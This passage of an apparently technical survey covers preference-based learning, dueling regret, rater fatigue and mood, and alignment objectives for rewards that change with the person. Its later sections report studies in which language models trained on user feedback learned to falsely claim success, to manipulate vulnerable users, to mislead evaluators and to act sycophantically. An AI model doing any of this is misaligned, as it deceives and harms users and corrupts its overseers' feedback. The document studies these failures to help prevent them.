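Several of these guarantees extend to comparisons when the aim is only to find a good policy. Ren and Xie replace the squared error in their reward model with the logistic loss for Bradley–Terry choices. The bound keeps its dependence on H and coverage but gains constants that depend on the preference curve and can be large. The error bound that Jia and colleagues prove contains e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and 485 million for V = 10. When two sessions differ greatly in value, the better one is nearly always chosen, so the choice gives little information about the size of the difference.

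Chen and colleagues compare each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy and get the same rate as for ratings, up to such constants. Their learner subtracts the reference policy's estimated value from its predictions, because comparisons reveal only differences. This works in a laboratory, but in a deployed product half of what users see would still come from the reference policy, even after the learned policy had improved.

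Dueling regret counts both outputs. If the learner plays policies π_{1,t} and π_{2,t} against each other in duel t, its dueling regret after T duels is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V(\pi^{*})-\frac{V(\pi_{1,t})+V(\pi_{2,t})}{2}\Big).$$

This measure stays low only if both policies become good. Kausik and colleagues recommend it for products that learn from their users' choices, since people want to be satisfied with both options.

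### Why rewarding wins fails

An obvious way to reuse a ratings algorithm for comparisons is to treat each pair of outputs as one large output. The state is then a pair of states, the action is a pair of actions, and the reward is the first output's reward minus the second's. A comparison in the original problem is a rating in the new one, so any algorithm for ratings can run on the new problem.

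But that algorithm will maximise V(π₁) − V(π₂), and the best way to do this is to pair the best policy with the worst. In each duel, the algorithm falls short of its maximum by

$$\big[V(\pi^{*})-V(\pi_{1,t})\big]+\big[V(\pi_{2,t})-V(\pi_{\min})\big],$$

where π_min is the worst policy. Neither bracket can be negative. If the algorithm learns well, so that the sum over all duels grows more slowly than T, both brackets must shrink on average. The first policy then approaches the best one and the second approaches the worst.

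Kausik and colleagues prove that dueling regret therefore grows linearly for every successful rating algorithm, unless all policies have the same value. In the fatigue example, the best sequence earns 3.17 and the worst earns 2.0. The algorithm would eventually lose 0.58 per duel, or about 583 over a thousand duels.

### A reduction that works

Kausik and colleagues instead look inside the rating algorithm and reuse its confidence sets. Their method repeats these steps:

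1. Using all earlier comparisons, keep every model of the rewards and transitions that fits. With POR-UCRL, this means fitting differences between rewards by least squares.
2. Keep only the policies that could still be optimal, meaning that at least one remaining model ranks them at least as high as every other policy.
3. Among these policies, play the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain, meaning that two remaining models disagree about it the most.
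4. Add the two trajectories and the comparison to the data.

Suppose the assistant's developer has two theories. In one, readers tire as in the running example. In the other, they never tire and every long answer is worth 1. The best sequence is "long, short, long, long" under the first theory and four long answers under the second. No other sequence is best under either theory, so the algorithm never gives a reader four short answers.

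The algorithm plays the two candidates against each other. With one comparison per duel, four long answers should win 24 per cent of the time if readers tire and 62 per cent if they don't. About 15 duels are enough to determine whether readers tire, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If they do, the duels add about 9 points of dueling regret. The algorithm then plays the best sequence against itself, which adds no further regret.

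The general proof works the same way. Both policies in a duel could be optimal, so for each one, some remaining model ranks it at least as high as the true best policy π*. If one of them is worse than π*, the remaining models must therefore disagree about how it compares with π*. Since π* is still a candidate, the algorithm could have compared that policy with π*, and it chose a pair at least as uncertain. The dueling regret of each duel is thus no larger than the uncertainty about the pair, which further comparisons reduce.

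With POR-UCRL's confidence sets, Kausik and colleagues get a bound on dueling regret of the same order as their bound for ratings. In terms of the largest dimensions over the feedback steps, it is at most

$$pS\sqrt{AHT}+p\sqrt{d_E\,d_C\,T},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also have a version that uses bonuses in place of confidence sets.

### The factor of nine

A comparison concerns two trajectories, so the proof depends on the eluder dimension of the differences f(τ) − f(τ′), not of the reward functions f themselves. To relate the two, Kausik and colleagues state that

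$$\dim_E(\bar{\mathcal F},\varepsilon)\le 9\,\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon/2),$$

where 𝓕 is the class of reward functions and 𝓕̄ is the class of their differences. The dimension appears under a square root in the regret bound, so a factor of nine would only triple the reward term.

Their proof uses the inequality a² + b² ≤ 2(a + b)², which is false when a = 1 and b = −1. The result is also false for some classes. One counterexample has 101 trajectories and 100 theories, where theory i gives every trajectory a reward of 10i, plus one extra point for trajectory i. The theories' rewards are so far apart that an accurate rating of any trajectory identifies the correct theory, and the eluder dimension is at most 2. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the 10i cancels. The learner then has to search for the one trajectory with the extra point, and the eluder dimension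 is at least 99, far above the result's limit of 18.

The reduction still holds if the bound uses the eluder dimension of the reward differences directly. When rewards are weighted sums of d known features, this barely changes the bound, because the differences are also weighted sums of d features. But ratings and comparisons are not equivalent for every class of rewards. Comparisons cancel out a mood that affects all answers equally, and the same cancellation can also remove information that would have made learning easy.

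### When the first output tires the reader of the second

In the model, the two outputs in a duel run in parallel, each with its own internal state. In the fatigue example, the reader would start both sequences at u = 0. A real person reads one first and brings any resulting fatigue to the other.

Suppose the rater reads four long answers and then the same four again. The first set has a reward of 2.0 and leaves the rater at u = 3, so the second has a reward of 0. If the rater judges each set by its reward when they read it, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The model predicts 50 per cent because the two sets are identical.

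Randomising the order makes identical outputs come out even, but it can still favour the worse of two different outputs. For a fresh reader, "long, short, long, short" earns 3.0 and "long, long, short, long" earns 2.83:

| Read first | Worth of "long, short, long, short" | Worth of "long, long, short, long" | Chance that the second sequence wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Long, short, long, short" | 3.0 | 2.83 | 46% |
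| "Long, long, short, long" | 1.67 | 2.83 | 76% |

When the two sequences are shown in random order, the worse one wins 61 per cent of the time. It leaves the reader at u = 2, which lowers the value of whatever comes next, whereas the better sequence leaves the reader fresh. A system trained on these comparisons would learn to prefer outputs that tire people.

A developer could treat the pair as one episode of 2H steps, with fatigue carrying over from the first output to the second. A decoder could represent this, but the comparison would no longer depend on the difference between two separate rewards, so the proof of the reduction would not apply. A break between the outputs would bring the rater's behavior closer to the model if it lasted long enough for the fatigue to wear off.

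## What measurements show about fatigue, mood and engagement

The best way to represent a rater's condition depends on how it changes labels. If the changes are random, treating them as noise is good enough. If labels drift smoothly during a session, a compact state that the learner updates step by step is suitable. A latent context suits differences between sessions that the rater's earlier work doesn't explain. Most of the measurements come from simpler tasks than preference comparison, and few include the rater's condition itself.

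### Preferences repeated three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose between chatbot answers that did or didn't use personal information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. This rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

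Random error could produce this result. If a person chooses one of two answers with probability 0.8 each time, two independent choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, closer pairs should also have more reversals. However, with only 29 slight and 46 strong preferences, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Some of the changes may not be reversals, because raters could also answer "about the same".

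A mood can change in three days, so a latent context could produce the same 68 per cent. The two explanations differ in how the changes would group together. If mood were responsible, one person's changes on the second day would tend to go the same way, for instance towards shorter answers. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether they did.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found steadier judgements in a related task. Annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Of 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical and the other eight changed by one point each, an average change of 0.33 points. This random error is small, but judging similarity depends less on taste than choosing a preferred answer does.

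### Three annotators over ten weeks

The most detailed record of change over weeks comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga et al., 2026). Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked separately through seven batches of about 500 tweets between mid-March and late May, and the software recorded the time of every label.

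Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random labelling. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", in which an annotator repeats a label without much thought. The trend was consistent for two annotators and weaker for the third.

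Run length also depends on the mix of labels. If an annotator labels every tweet carefully and the tweets come in random order, the average run is

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where p_i is the share of label i. Three equally common labels give an average of 1.5. If positive tweets fell to 5 per cent and the other two labels shared the rest equally, the average would be 1.83. A shift in the content of the tweets could therefore produce the whole increase. The mix in the released dataset, about 15 per cent positive, 42 per cent negative and 43 per cent neutral, gives 1.62.

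Working speed didn't explain the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest increase in speed came while agreement was still high. The best predictor was how far apart in time the three annotators had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
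| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Agreement drops sharply when two students label the same tweet more than a minute apart, then stays level for gaps of up to a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. Energy probably doesn't explain the sharp drop, because it hardly changes in a few minutes. Students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other were only a few tweets apart in the queue, since each tweet took 9 to 20 seconds. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have been sitting together and talking. The later batches had both longer gaps and lower agreement, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of the date.

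Data from three annotators can show that labelling changed during this project, but not how common such changes are. If each annotator's runs were as likely to shorten as to lengthen, all three annotators' runs would lengthen by chance one time in eight. Agreement between annotators also doesn't measure the direction of a shift, since annotators who shift together still agree.

The decline, if it is real, happens over weeks, so a compact state that resets every session cannot represent it. The sharpest drop coincided with end-of-term tests and deadlines. These pressures come from outside the task, which favours representing the decline with a latent context.

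### Changes within a session

For CIFAR-10H, a 2019 dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat and truck. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy in the first and second halves of the session. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers, or 0.7 per cent. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

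Most of these falls are too large to be due to chance. A worker with a steady accuracy of 95 per cent, close to the average, would lose more than ten points by chance less than once in a thousand sessions. Other workers labelled the same photographs accurately, so harder photographs don't explain the falls. But the count leaves out workers who improved, so it doesn't show whether workers as a group got worse.

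Individual workers' accuracy sometimes changed within a session in ways that a rule adding a little fatigue after every item would not predict. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply, as if they had stopped paying attention. Another briefly dropped to about 15 per cent accuracy, close to guessing, and then recovered fully. A third improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These patterns suggest a hidden state that can switch abruptly for reasons that aren't visible in the history. For the great majority of workers, though, treating errors as noise looks reasonable.

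Mou and colleagues also tested whether tracking these changes is useful. They trained systems to decide, for each photograph, whether to answer themselves or hand it to the person. In replays of the three workers' real answers, a recurrent network that used time and past accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. The smallest gain was within the margin of error.

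Most of the benefit came from learning when in the session each worker tended to fail. In simulations, the network did at most 0.36 points worse without any feedback on the worker's recent accuracy. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that the test replayed, so the network already had information about when each worker's attention would lapse. With a new rater, it would have to rely much more on feedback.

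*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) also found a warm-up period, with annotators speeding up over roughly their first 25 tweets, and possible signs of fatigue later on. Comparing only the start and end of a session can therefore mix the effects of practice with those of fatigue.

### Time of day and breaks

Most of the evidence on working hours in these studies comes from radiology. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Readers raised more false alarms in the late morning, but that alone does not show that they became less accurate overall, because a reader who becomes more cautious may also catch more cancers.

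They also describe a 2021 study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the version that a senior colleague approved. The match generally worsened during the day. It improved somewhat around midday, possibly because of lunch breaks, but this improvement was smaller towards the end of the week. The pattern resembles the fatigue equation from the handgrip experiments, in which rest removes one kind of fatigue and leaves another. It is the best support here for a compact state that rises with work and falls with rest over a day, though part of that state would have to carry over between days.

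Both findings are observational or come from a specialised task, and similarity between reports is only an indirect measure of accuracy. The kinds of cases may also vary by hour. Scans can be read correctly or incorrectly, so a tired radiologist makes mistakes, whereas a tired rater comparing two essays may just prefer something shorter.

### Mood, and what raters say about it

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with workers about labelling hate speech. One worker said that their mood on the day could lead them to label a tweet as not hate speech. Another said they left the computer about every 30 minutes during such work, which they didn't need to do on other tasks. These accounts make it plausible that mood affects content moderation, but they don't show how many labels change.

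*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology, using labels that depend directly on a reader's reaction. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. They saw the sentences in random order without knowing the source, and 80 early items reappeared without warning.

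The first annotator gave the same label 76 per cent of the time and the second 84 per cent. The changes look like random error because they were roughly balanced. For example, the first annotator moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it.

The evidence for change over time is less clear. Among uses from 2026 papers, the first annotator found 11.5 per cent annoying in the first half and 11.6 per cent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The second annotator's rate rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent. A difference between days would support a latent context, but the two halves contained different sentences, and one person's change on one occasion is weak evidence.

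The first annotator also felt they were becoming more annoyed as the work went on, but the labels showed no such trend. Zamaraeva and colleagues divided the work into fifths and found rates of 6, 11, 10, 12 and 8 per cent. Rater self-reports may therefore be a poor guide to the labels, even when the feeling is genuine. Both annotators knew the study's hypotheses and one was watching for this effect, so ordinary raters may behave differently.

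### Assigning work by fatigue

Some researchers have designed systems that respond to fatigue. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's dissertation (Mortágua, 2025), describes a recommender that assigns each item to an annotator by ranking those available on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Mortágua tested it on five standard datasets, including handwritten digits and records of breast tumours, and found that it reduced labelling errors compared with a method that ignored mood and fatigue. The accuracy of the trained models improved less.

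Mortágua simulated all the annotators, basing their daily mood cycles on earlier research, and set fatigue to worsen performance by 2 per cent in one series of tests and 4 per cent in another. The tests measured how much the recommender helps when fatigue has these effects and the system knows each annotator's fatigue level. They don't show that fatigue has these effects on real people, and they don't address the harder problem of estimating a state that the system can't see.

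Mou and colleagues also ran an experiment on chest X-rays, which has a similar limitation. They based a simulated radiologist on the daily pattern in the trainee reports, scaled to the accuracy range of real radiologists. The resulting changes in accuracy were too small to affect which cases the system should hand over, so they exaggerated them until accuracy ranged from about 50 to 100 per cent before comparing the methods. The time-aware systems did better, but the need to exaggerate suggests that the effects of ordinary fatigue may often be too small to justify modelling separately, at least for decisions of this kind.

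### A dataset that could separate the explanations

Existing data are consistent with too many explanations, partly because researchers often analyse who the annotators are but not when they worked. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label offensive language differently, leaves out the effects of batches, item order and annotators' consistency with themselves. Those effects can be large. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators marked 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech first, and 39.3 per cent when they were asked about offensive language first. If the form changed halfway through a project, the resulting shift in labels could easily be mistaken for a change in the raters.

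A dataset that could settle the matter for preference comparisons would need rater identifiers and a timestamp for every label, so that analysts could follow each person through a session and from one day to the next. It would also need the following:

- **Random item order, separately for each rater.** Each pair of answers then appears early for some people and late for others, so a difference between early and late choices can't come from harder material. The two answers should also swap sides at random.
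- **Repeated pairs, both within a session and on later days.** These separate a change in the rater from a difference between items. Raters may remember a pair they saw an hour ago, which would inflate agreement within a session, so the comparison between raters who saw it early and late is a necessary check.
- **Breaks at random times and of random lengths.** When people choose their own breaks, the most tired probably take the most, and breaks can then appear to cause fatigue.
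- **Short reports of tiredness and mood at the start of each session and after breaks.** These would show whether differences between sessions match anything the rater can describe.

The instructions and screen layout should stay the same throughout. Each representation then predicts a different pattern:

| Pattern in the labels | Representation it favours |
|---|---|
| Repeated choices change equally often after any gap, and the changes balance out | Label noise |
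| Choices shift gradually with the amount of work and shift back after breaks | Compact state updated step by step |
| One earlier item keeps affecting choices in a way that no simple running state captures | Quantity decoded from the full history |
| Choices differ from the first items of a session, and earlier work doesn't predict how | Latent context |

The dataset would have to be fairly large. To detect a shift of size δ in an even choice, with an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

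$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

independent labels in each of two conditions. For the average shift of 0.03 in the earlier example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, that is about 4,400 labels per condition, or 8,700 in total. This is more than eight times the number of judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Labels from the same session are not fully independent, so the real requirement would be higher.

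In that example, the average change is small because only a fifth of the labels come from raters in the shifted state, whose choices change by 0.15. If the researchers could identify those raters, they would need only about 175 labels per condition. Recording each rater's state could therefore reduce the number of labels needed about 25-fold.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the design should distinguish two ways distressing material could affect raters. It could affect them during preference work itself, or strain could carry over from separate shifts of safety labelling. The first effect would appear as drift within a session after upsetting prompts. The second would appear at the start of a session and depend on the rater's previous assignments, so the dataset would also need a record of those. Without that record, the carried-over strain would be a latent context for the learner.

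## Whether a system should correct for the rater's state or try to improve it

A developer with a complete record of when raters are tired would still have to decide what to do about it. A model of the rater's state can help a system keep the rater in a good state or remove the effect of that state from the ratings, so the same data can lead to opposite behaviour.

If the rater is a user, their mood and tiredness are part of how well the system is serving them. The PORRL objective suits this case because it credits a policy for managing the rater's state. An annotator, by contrast, usually represents other people or a standard of quality. The customers who will read the answers don't share the mood or tiredness that a shift produces in the annotator, so the developer wants ratings without those effects.

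In the fatigue example, a user does best with "long, short, long, long", where the short answer lets the reader recover. Now suppose that the reader is an annotator, and that each answer will go to a different customer who reads nothing else. The developer needs to know what a rested reader would say about each answer, so the objective replaces the actual state with a fixed reference state u*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h} r_h(s_h,u^{*},a_h)\Big].$$

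With u* = 0, a long answer is always worth 1 and a short one 1/2, so the assistant should give only long answers. The annotator's falling ratings are then a side effect of the shift and not a reason to give shorter answers.

A rested reader can be the wrong reference when many customers are exhausted. If a fraction q of customers arrive exhausted, at u = 3, and the rest are fresh, a long answer is worth 1 − q on average, and short answers are better once q exceeds one half.

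Correcting ratings is also harder than serving the user, because the learner has to infer what rating the same person would have given in a different state, rather than only predict the reward after each history. That inference is easy in the running example, since everyone is fresh for the first answer. It is harder if annotators arrive tired, or if an answer makes sense only as the fourth turn of a conversation.

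### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general framework for this choice, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the observed state:

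$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

DR-MDPs assume that the person's state θ and its dynamics are known, which leaves only the question of which θ to judge the system by. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state the person could reach. The fatigue example is ambiguous because four long answers are best if all are judged by a fresh reader's standard, while four short ones are best by an exhausted reader's standard.

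Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob values exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once the theories have influenced him, he values further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's values at the time, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Under this scoring, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him at every step.

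Under one definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy makes the person's state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition is neutral about whether the influence is good or bad, so it covers tiring a reader, teaching a student and manipulating someone.

They also prove that such incentives are common over long horizons. In their theorem, a person has two possible states, and the system can move the person permanently from the first to the second. If the average long-run reward after the move is higher than the best available without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises reward as the person experiences it will cause the move, even if the person would not have wanted it beforehand.

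### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of a person's states they use to judge each action. The table applies them to the fatigue example. The inactive system there is an assistant that gives only short answers, which keeps the reader at u = 0.

| Notion of alignment | State that judges the answers | Answers it favours | Worth to the reader at the time |
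|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The state at each step | Long, short, long, long | 3.17 |
| Final reward | The state at the end | Long, short, long, short, or long, long, short, short | 3.00 or 2.67 |
| Initial reward | The state at the start | Four long | 2.00 |
| Natural shifts reward | The state the person would have been in under inaction | Four long | 2.00 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The state at each step, which the system may not alter | Short, short, short, long | 2.50 |
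| Myopic reward | The current state, looking one step ahead | Long, long, short, long | 2.83 |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer chooses | Four long if it is "rested", four short if it is "exhausted" | 2.00 |
| ParetoUD | All reachable states, none of which may prefer inaction | Four short | 2.00 |

The last column necessarily favours real-time reward because it measures what that objective maximises. Four long answers would score 4 by a rested reader's standard.

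Real-time reward, which is also the PORRL objective, is the one that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Final reward gives even more freedom to influence people, because it ignores their earlier preferences. In the fatigue example, final reward only makes the assistant finish with a short answer, so that the reader is rested when judging the session. But it would also reward flattery just before the judgment. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF for language models similar to final reward, since raters judge an output after reading it.

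Initial reward seems safer because the system gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet. But it can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns, it will keep encouraging those patterns. Initial reward can also make people miserable by their own later standards. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial wishes would make him a poet and keep him one despite his unhappiness.

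Natural shifts reward allows for the ways people change on their own, but gives no credit for helping them change for the better. It also doesn't prevent influence, as the four long answers show. The constrained version does prevent influence, but it often leaves the system few options besides inaction and would rule out much of what a good teacher does.

Shortening a system's planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence but leaves the delayed harms of others out of its objective. A myopic system cannot plan to manipulate people over a long period, but it may still choose clickbait, which attracts a click now and reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

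Correcting ratings to what the rater would give when rested is a form of privileged reward. The designer has to justify choosing that state, and the policy can still move people out of it. In the fatigue example, the policy that follows the rested reader's standard leaves the reader exhausted.

ParetoUD accepts only policies that every reachable self finds at least as good as inaction. It then rules out any of these policies if another is better for some selves and no worse for the rest. In the table it permits no long answers, because even one makes the session worse by an exhausted reader's standard. This result depends heavily on what counts as inaction. If inaction meant giving no answer at all, which is worth nothing to anyone, all sixteen sequences would pass.

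These examples are too simple to show how often each objective fails in practice, but they do show that knowing everything about a person's changing preferences would not settle which objective to use. Carroll and colleagues also point out that interpreting the same mathematics differently can reverse one's conclusion. Suppose u measured how much the reader had learned, so that another long explanation was worth less to someone who already knew the subject. The numbers would stay the same, but the later judgement would now be the better informed one.

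### Fatigue or a better-considered opinion

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*, which asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard.

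Among 196 of the participants, choices came to depend on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Mental fatigue could explain this, in which case a system should learn from their earlier choices. Or they could have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

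Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP framework but argue that a system cannot avoid influencing preferences. They cite research in which people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options. Even a rested rater therefore has no preference that is independent of how someone asks for it. They want developers to govern how preferences change, with limits on manipulation, so that the changes rest on accurate beliefs and people endorse them on reflection.

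This is a fair objection to treating inaction as neutral. But people may endorse a change on reflection because the system has already influenced them, as Bob would, so the criteria need some check from outside the conversation.

Developers also influence raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge behaviour in a simple grid world by the reward it collected or by how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. Their later choices matched the model they had been taught more closely than a control group's did. The designers chose this influence openly before labelling began, which makes it easier to defend than influence a system learns because it raises ratings.

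### Systems that learn to influence their raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such influence emerges in training. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

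They then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, with background details that hinted at gullibility or dependence. Even when just 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In effect, it inferred a hidden trait of the rater from the history without being given a decoder or asked to model the user. The conversations were only one exchange long, so a short horizon did not prevent this. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

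The users were language models and the hints were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used human evaluators. Training the model made them approve more of its answers, including more wrong ones, but didn't make the answers more likely to be correct. The system changed its raters' beliefs, which are also part of θ.

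In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but OpenAI thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse.

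*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases where the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. The most common type of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-ups than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written.

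The higher ratings are only a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant. Even so, approval at the time is poor evidence that a conversation has left someone better off, which weakens the case for using thumbs-ups to measure whether a system has improved a user's state.

### What a tired rater's label is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that paid annotators can have when they label outputs: extending the designers' judgement to new cases, providing evidence, and exercising authority over how the system behaves. The role affects how to treat a label from someone who is tired or upset.

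If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Coyne classifies this way, used 75 per cent agreement with the researchers as a soft threshold when selecting annotators. On this view, a tired rater's label is wrong if it differs from what the designers would have said. The rater's own rested opinion is useful only as a guide to the designers' view.

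A tired rater's labels are less reliable on factual questions, such as whether a dosage is correct, so the developer should give them less weight or ask someone else. Distress is more complicated, because a rater's distress after reading a message may be good evidence that the message is distressing. Removing every effect of the rater's mood would remove that evidence.

Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, in which case the developer needs a representative range of states as well as people. If many users read the assistant's answers late at night, a good sample includes tired annotators, and correcting all their labels to a rested state would misrepresent the users.

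Designers have the least room to correct labels if raters are treated as having authority. A label then counts because of who gave it, much as a vote does, so designers may not replace it with their estimate of what a calmer person would have chosen, though they can offer the rater a break beforehand or a chance to reconsider. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has this authority. It requires a random or representative group, and probably the company's consent to be bound by it. Few annotation projects meet that standard, so this objection to correcting labels seldom applies at present.

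Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality, such as designers' judgement for tone, evidence for factual accuracy and authority for political controversies. The same division would work for fatigue. A developer could correct a tired annotator's factual mistakes but keep their preference for shorter answers.

### Choosing an objective

The best argument for improving the rater's state, rather than correcting for it, is that users have to live with the state they are in. An assistant that gives an exhausted person a long answer because they would have liked it when rested is favoring their hypothetical preferences over their current ones. It also overrides the person's own view of what they want, which is hard to justify when the only evidence is a pattern in their ratings.

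A system that earns reward by changing people's states, however, will use whatever works, and flattery earns as much as rest if it has the same effect on the measured state. Correcting ratings to a fixed reference state removes the direct gain from changing the rater, though the system's answers may still change the rater as a side effect. Correction also matters because a small group of annotators shapes the answers everyone else gets, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove the effect of a mood they share.

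For a personal assistant, the first argument seems stronger as long as the developer restricts how the system may affect the user. For annotators whose labels train a general product, correction is the better default. The developer should still look after them, but through working conditions rather than through the policy. Better conditions would reduce the need for correction, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that pay, psychological support and limits on upsetting material may improve the data as well as the raters' lives.

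Before choosing an objective, a designer therefore has to specify:

- **Whom the reward represents.** It could be the rater, future users, the company or a factual standard. One product may need different answers for different qualities.
- **Which state should judge.** "As the first item of the day, after a night's sleep" is something a developer can test. "The rater's true preference" is not.
- **How the system may change that state.** Suggesting a break may be acceptable where hiding an error is not. The restriction has to apply to the system's actions, because both could produce the same improvement in mood.
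- **When the judgement takes place.** A false booking confirmation earns a thumbs-up on the day and a complaint at the airport.
- **Who can overrule a rating, and why.** If a company adjusts ratings to a state it has chosen and then presents the result as what users want, it keeps control while appearing to have given it away.
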